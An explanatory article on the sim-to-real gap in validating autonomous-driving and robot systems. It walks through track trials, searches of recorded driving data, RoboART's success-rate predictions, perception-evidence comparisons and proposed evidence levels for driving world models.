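Repeating a simulated run can rule out bad luck, but it can't show what would happen on a real table or street. Researchers call the difference between simulated and real behaviour the sim-to-real gap. It can cause false alarms, which are failures that occur in simulation but not in the same scene in reality, for example because the renderer drew a shadow badly. It can also cause missed failures, which occur only in reality, perhaps because the simulator leaves out glare on a wet road or dirt on the lens.

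### Why one agreement figure isn't enough

Suppose a tester runs 1,000 scenes both in a simulator and on a real road, with these invented results:

| | Fails in reality | Safe in reality | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails in simulation | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Safe in simulation | 20 | 880 | 900 |
| Total | 60 | 940 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 100 simulated failures also occur in the real world, so engineers who fix all of them will spend more than half of their effort on problems that don't exist. The simulator also misses 20 of the 60 real failures. Improving one of these rates can make the other worse. For example, if the tester also counts near misses in simulation as failures, the simulator will catch more real failures but raise more false alarms.

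Simulated and real outcomes match in 920 of the 1,000 scenes, or 92%. A simulator that never reported a failure would be useless, yet its outcomes would match in 940, so overall agreement is a poor measure when failures are rare.

Many physical trials concentrate on scenes that failed in simulation, the top row of the table. Ruan and colleagues, for instance, filmed objects in the poses that had fooled models in AdvDreamer's images. Such trials show how many simulated failures also occur in reality, but not how many real failures the search missed. To find those, a tester must also rebuild scenes that passed in simulation, which takes many trials. In the table, one in 45 of these scenes fails in reality, so 15 chosen at random would include no failures about 71% of the time.

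### A pedestrian on a test track

In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), Fremont, Kim and colleagues repeated both safe and unsafe simulated cases with a real self-driving car at GoMentum Station, a closed test site in California. They built a detailed 3D copy of part of the site from laser scans and tens of thousands of photographs, then loaded it into a simulator that can run a car's complete driving software.

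In their scenario, the car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian crosses the road, hesitates partway, then walks on. They fixed the starting positions and varied three numbers: how long the pedestrian waits before setting off (7 to 15 seconds), how far the pedestrian walks before hesitating, and how long the hesitation lasts. They described the scenario in Scenic, and VerifAI sampled test cases, scored each run and sorted the cases into safe and unsafe. The researchers then picked cases representing different kinds of behaviour and ran them on the track with a pedestrian dummy.

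Of the cases that were unsafe in simulation, 62.5% were also unsafe on the track, and the car hit the dummy in at least one run. Of the cases that were safe in simulation, 93.3% were also safe on the track, with no collisions. The smallest whole numbers that give these percentages are 5 out of 8 and 14 out of 15. If those are the actual counts, the true share of simulated failures that persist on the track could be anywhere from about 24% to 91%, and the share of "safe" cases that turn out unsafe could be from almost zero to 32%. If the counts include repeated runs of the same case, these ranges should be wider, because such runs are not independent.

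The share of real failures that a simulator finds depends on how common failures are in the scenario, as well as on the percentages from the track. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 scenes, or 2%, fail in simulation and that the track percentages apply. Of those 200 scenes, 125 would also fail in reality. But so would 6.7% of the other 9,800, or about 650, so the simulator would have found only 16% of the real failures despite the figure of 93.3%. If half of all scenes failed in simulation, it would have found 90% of them.

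A track run can differ from its simulation for several reasons. The tester has less control over the surroundings, the equipment that moves the dummy can't reproduce every movement the simulator allows, and the driving software adds some variation. Repeated simulations of the same case also differed from each other, though less than the track runs differed from the simulations. The car and the pedestrian followed similar paths in simulation and on the track, but how close they came to each other differed.

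Such differences matter most when a run's safety score is close to zero. If the score is just below zero, a slightly earlier step by the dummy can make the run safe. Some of the simulated failures that didn't recur may therefore have been borderline cases rather than simulator errors. Comparing the scores as well as the pass-or-fail results would help tell the two apart.

The study mainly tests motion and timing. The search didn't vary the light, the weather or anyone's appearance, and the simulator contained a copy of the junction where the car drove. Simulated and real results could agree less in a search over colours and lighting on a generic street.

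3DB, a toolkit released in 2021, renders objects while varying their pose, background, lighting and other factors, and records when an image classifier fails. Its developers also arranged real objects to match rendered scenes, photographed them, and concluded that their findings carried over to the physical world. This supports using rendered scenes to find a classifier's errors, but single photographs can't show whether an error lasts long enough to cause a system-level failure.

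### Finding the same scene in recordings

Rebuilding scenes is slow, and companies and universities have already recorded and labelled many hours of real driving. Kim and colleagues propose searching these recordings for instances of a simulated failure. A tester describes the failure as a Scenic program, finds recordings that match it and runs the vision model on their images.

A recording matches if the program could have produced it. Its first moment must be a scene that the program allows, and each road user must then behave for a minimum length of time in a way the program allows. The recording may also contain objects that the program doesn't mention.

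The table shows this step by step for a recording that matches the lane-change program, whose distance threshold is chosen at random between 1 and 15 metres.

| Step | Distance | Allowed by the program | Recorded behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 m | follow lane | follow lane |
| 1 | 14 m | follow lane or change lanes | follow lane |
| 2 | 10 m | follow lane or change lanes | change lanes |
| 3 | 6.0 m | follow lane or change lanes | change lanes |
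| 4 | 1.4 m | follow lane or change lanes | follow lane |

The threshold might be 14.5 metres or 5 metres, so both behaviours are possible at 14 metres. A car that changed lanes at 20 metres would not match.

The algorithm also has to work out which recorded car corresponds to which car in the scenario. It tries assignments one at a time until it finds a match or has tried them all. With two cars there are only two possible assignments, but with eight there can be 40,320, and a search with eight objects exceeded the 10-second limit.

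Kim and colleagues tested the algorithm on 20 videos from the nuScenes driving dataset, five for each of four scenarios. It gave the right answer for 16, compared with 12 for GPT-4o and 9 for Claude 3.5. The comparison favours the algorithm, which received the labels while the two vision-language models received only the video. The models also had to identify the objects correctly to score a point. The algorithm's errors came from faulty labels. In one video, a car turned left, but the program that labels behaviour switched its label from a left turn to a right turn.

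The experiment shows that the search can find matching recordings. Kim and colleagues did not test whether a simulated failure recurs in them. That test would also need similar recordings that don't match. For example, a detector's failure in 6 of 20 matching videos would support the simulated result only if the detector failed less often in the non-matching ones.

The labels also limit which failures a tester can look for. The experiment's labels covered positions, directions, types of object, lanes and behaviour. VerifAI's search found that a network missed traffic cones in front of an orange vehicle, and finding real examples of that would require labels for colour. If a search of the real dataset finds no match, the scenario is missing from that dataset, but the failure could still be real. Because a recording doesn't change in response to the system's actions, the method can confirm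 a component-level error but not the collision that might follow from it.

### Predicting failures from edited photographs

In *Predictive Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025) used a program called RoboART to predict the success rates of robot policies from real pictures, without building a simulator.

It takes photographs from the start of normal episodes and uses an image generator to edit them, for example by adding a black rubbish bin or making the lighting blue. The generator makes four versions of each photograph, and a vision-language model picks the one that best follows the editing instruction or rejects them all.

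The program next measures how unfamiliar each edited picture is to the policy. The policy's network converts a picture o into a list of numbers φ(o), from which it computes the robot's movements. RoboART compares this list with those of the k most similar training pictures:

d(o) = average over the k nearest oᵢ of [ 1 − cos(φ(o), φ(oᵢ)) ]

The prediction is then:

predicted success rate = share of edited pictures with d(o) ≤ τ

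Both policies in the study succeeded in about 65% of normal trials, so the program sets the threshold τ so that about 65% of unaltered pictures have a distance of τ or less. If 90 of 100 pictures with a higher table have distances above τ, the predicted success rate is 10%. Because φ comes from the policy itself, a new object that the policy ignores should have little effect on the prediction.

Majumdar and colleagues compared the predictions with more than 500 trials on a real robot arm picking up objects. They tested two policies under twelve changes: three colours of light, three colours of table, four extra objects, a person standing close by and a different table height. They ran at least 20 trials for each combination of policy and change. The average difference between predicted and measured success rates was 0.10 for one policy and 0.19 for the other. Ranking the twelve changes by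 predicted success rate matched the measured ranking fairly well, with rank correlations of 0.8 and 0.7, where 1 is a perfect match.

Changing the table height by a few centimetres lowered one policy's success rate from about 65% to about 10%, even though the policy had been trained on more than 3,000 demonstrations. A person standing near the table made almost no difference. RoboART correctly predicted that changing the table height would do more harm.

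The researchers describe an error of 0.19 as roughly what chance would produce in 20 trials, which seems too generous. With a true success rate of 50%, chance alone would make the measured rate differ from it by about 0.09 on average. The error of 0.10 is therefore close to the lowest that 20 trials could be expected to show, while 0.19 is about twice as large. The researchers also used different settings for the two policies, including a different k, and the second policy's predictions depended on those settings. The error could be larger for a new policy if nobody has yet found suitable settings for it.

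Predictions were no more accurate with photographs of the real changed scenes than with edited pictures. The average errors were 0.20 and 0.21, although there were only about 20 photographs for each change, compared with 100 edited pictures. Better editing may therefore not remove the error, because part of it probably comes from treating unfamiliarity as failure, when a policy can succeed in an unfamiliar scene and fail in a familiar one.

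RoboART can also miss failures whose causes aren't visible in the first picture. If an object is heavier than usual but looks the same, the edited picture will be identical to the original. Lighting edits did not change the objects' shadows, and because each of the two cameras' pictures was edited separately, a new object could appear in inconsistent places.

The predictions still helped decide which training data to collect. Majumdar and colleagues recorded about an hour of demonstrations in each of the three conditions where the policy was predicted to perform worst: blue light, a blue table and a different table height. After retraining, the policy succeeded two to seven times as often in those conditions, and two to five times as often with other colours of light and table. The experiment compared the retrained policy only with the original, so it doesn't show whether three hours of demonstrations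 in randomly chosen conditions would have worked as well.

### The same output for a different reason

A model can give the same output in a real and a simulated scene but rely on different parts of the picture. Suppose a steering model uses the lane markings in real photographs but the shape of the sky in rendered ones. Its steering angles may match in both, but a search that moves the simulated lane markings will reveal little about how the model would react if real ones were in different positions.

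Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, measured how often this might happen. They used 96 pairs of scenes from KITTI, a set of real driving recordings, and Virtual KITTI 2, a computer-generated copy of some of those drives. Ten image generators each made a synthetic picture from a map of the road, cars and other objects in the virtual scene. The researchers then compared how three vision models processed the real and synthetic pictures. One model predicts a steering angle, one marks the drivable area, and one marks lane lines.

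To find out what a model relies on, they searched for a small change to the picture x that would shift the model's output:

minimise over x′: (s(x′) − s*)² + w · mean|x′ − x| + λ · TV(x′)

Here s(x′) is the output as a single number, and s* is the original output shifted by 0.1. The weight w penalises large changes, and TV penalises rough, speckled pictures. The places where x′ differs from x matter most to the output. The researchers averaged these differences over a grid of 16 by 16 cells. They then measured the difference in evidence as the mean squared difference between the real and synthetic grids.

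If matching outputs were a good sign of matching evidence, the difference in evidence would shrink as agreement between outputs rose, and the rank correlation between the two would be close to −1. A value near 0 means they have little relation.

| Model | Average output agreement (1 = identical) | Correlation with difference in evidence | The same, in two other scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | 0.32 | +0.22 | −0.07 |
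| Drivable area | 0.45 | −0.14 | −0.05 |
| Lane lines | 0.12 | −0.09 | −0.02 |

The agreement scores use different scales, so they can't be compared between models. All the correlations are weak. A standard measure of how similar two pictures look to people was also weakly related to the difference in evidence. The one exception was for the drivable-area model in the two other scenes, where pictures that were more accurate by another measure of visual similarity tended to have more similar evidence, with a correlation of −0.41.

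Safaei and colleagues also counted comparisons that scored well for appearance and output but badly for evidence. They found 426 among 2,880, or 14.8%. They would expect 13.5% if the two kinds of score were unrelated, so good scores for appearance and output, which testers usually check, did not make a change of evidence less likely.

A weak correlation could also mean that the measurement doesn't work. To check, the researchers trained one copy of the steering model to read the angle from a small patch in the corner of the picture, and another to keep using the road. On 60 test pictures, both copies matched the original model's output equally well, but the measured difference in evidence was 2.1 times as large for the copy that used the patch. The method therefore detected a known change in what the model relied on. A similar test for the other two models did not work.

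A serious weakness of these results is that the average agreement in the table is low, so the outputs for real and synthetic pictures often differed considerably. A "good" match was good only compared with the other pictures, and the researchers' example for lane lines had an agreement score of just 0.20. Three of the ten generators also produced badly distorted pictures, although the correlations stayed weak without them. The study therefore gives little evidence about good simulators, where the outputs match closely.

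The measure of evidence is also unreliable for two of the models. When Safaei and colleagues recalculated it from the model's gradients, the two versions agreed well for drivable area (correlation 0.87) but hardly at all for steering (0.13) and lane lines (0.11). A noisy measure correlates weakly with almost anything. The drivable-area result is the most trustworthy of the three, and it also shows only a weak relation.

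In *C-DFF*, Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026) tried to make such differences easier to interpret. They used 2,126 pairs of frames from KITTI and Virtual KITTI 2 and averaged the evidence over each kind of object, such as road, building or sky. In the virtual frames, the steering model relied more on terrain, walls and sky, and less on traffic signs, trucks and buildings. A developer could use such a list to decide which parts of a simulator to improve first.

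The list for steering is doubtful, however. In a check of 50 pictures, the search for a changed picture typically ended about 0.40 from the intended output, but the researchers counted a search as successful only if it came within 0.08. The areas marked for steering therefore often show a change that didn't have the intended effect. The searches for the other two models came much closer to their targets.

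### When a simulated test counts as evidence

Regulators and standards bodies accept imperfect simulators. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, allows manufacturers to use simulation to verify their safety concept if they show that the tool is valid for the scenario in question and that its results correlate with physical tests.

Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues (2026), in *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict*, draw two principles from established practice. The first is that a simulator must be accurate enough for a stated purpose. A simulator for testing emergency braking, for example, needs accurate distances and brakes but may not need accurate clouds. The second is that developers must state the conditions in which their claims apply. Oefinger and colleagues find this principle in ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise even when nothing has broken,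 and in ISO standards on test scenarios and operating conditions. They summarize these standards as treating anything outside the stated conditions as a source of risk.

Their own concern is world models, neural networks that generate video of what would happen next if a car or robot took a certain action. Some researchers already use them to test driving and robot policies. An ordinary simulator computes motion from equations that engineers can check one by one, but a world model learns everything from recordings, and most driving recordings show people driving normally. If a policy under test swerves sharply or brakes too late, the world model must predict the result of an action it has rarely seen, and safety tests often focus on such actions.

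Oefinger and colleagues propose five levels of evidence. A world model must pass each level before moving to the next.

| Level | What its developers must show |
|---|---|
| L0 | The video looks plausible and stays coherent. |
| L1 | Different actions lead to correspondingly different videos. |
| L2 | Reactions match reality within a stated range of conditions and length of time, and the system detects and refuses anything outside it. |
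| L3 | Testers can detect failures at and beyond the edge of this range and tell whether the simulator or the policy caused them. |
| L4 | Within the range, success in simulation predicts success in reality. |

A test result would count as safety evidence only at L4. L4 requires proof from the same kind of comparison that Fremont and colleagues made on the track, so a world model doesn't remove the need for physical tests.

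Oefinger and colleagues tried out the lower levels by comparing two driving world models, Vista and Epona, on 400 clips. They used another network to estimate the manoeuvre and path shown in each generated video, then compared these estimates with the command.

| Measure | Vista | Epona |
|---|---|---|
| Visual difference from real video (lower is better) | 151.3 | 159.4 |
| The same, with more weight on motion (lower is better) | 51.6 | 86.1 |
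| Commanded manoeuvre carried out | 33% | 54% |
| Average distance from the commanded path | 4.56 m | 2.35 m |
| Time before the average error exceeds 1.8 m | 1.6 s | 3.2 s |

Random manoeuvres would match the command 12.5% of the time, so both models respond to commands. Vista makes more realistic video, but Epona follows commands much better, so someone who chose a test simulator by its appearance would pick the wrong one.

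Two models are too few to show how often appearance and response to commands diverge. The comparison was also slightly unequal because the researchers generated Epona's videos themselves but used existing ones for Vista. Neither model has passed L2. The times in the last row show how long the video follows the command, not how long it matches reality. Nobody tested whether the models refuse unfamiliar situations. The times are still short. A car travelling at 20 m/s needs 2.5 seconds to stop if it brakes at 8 m/s², so Vista's average error would exceed the limit before the car stopped.
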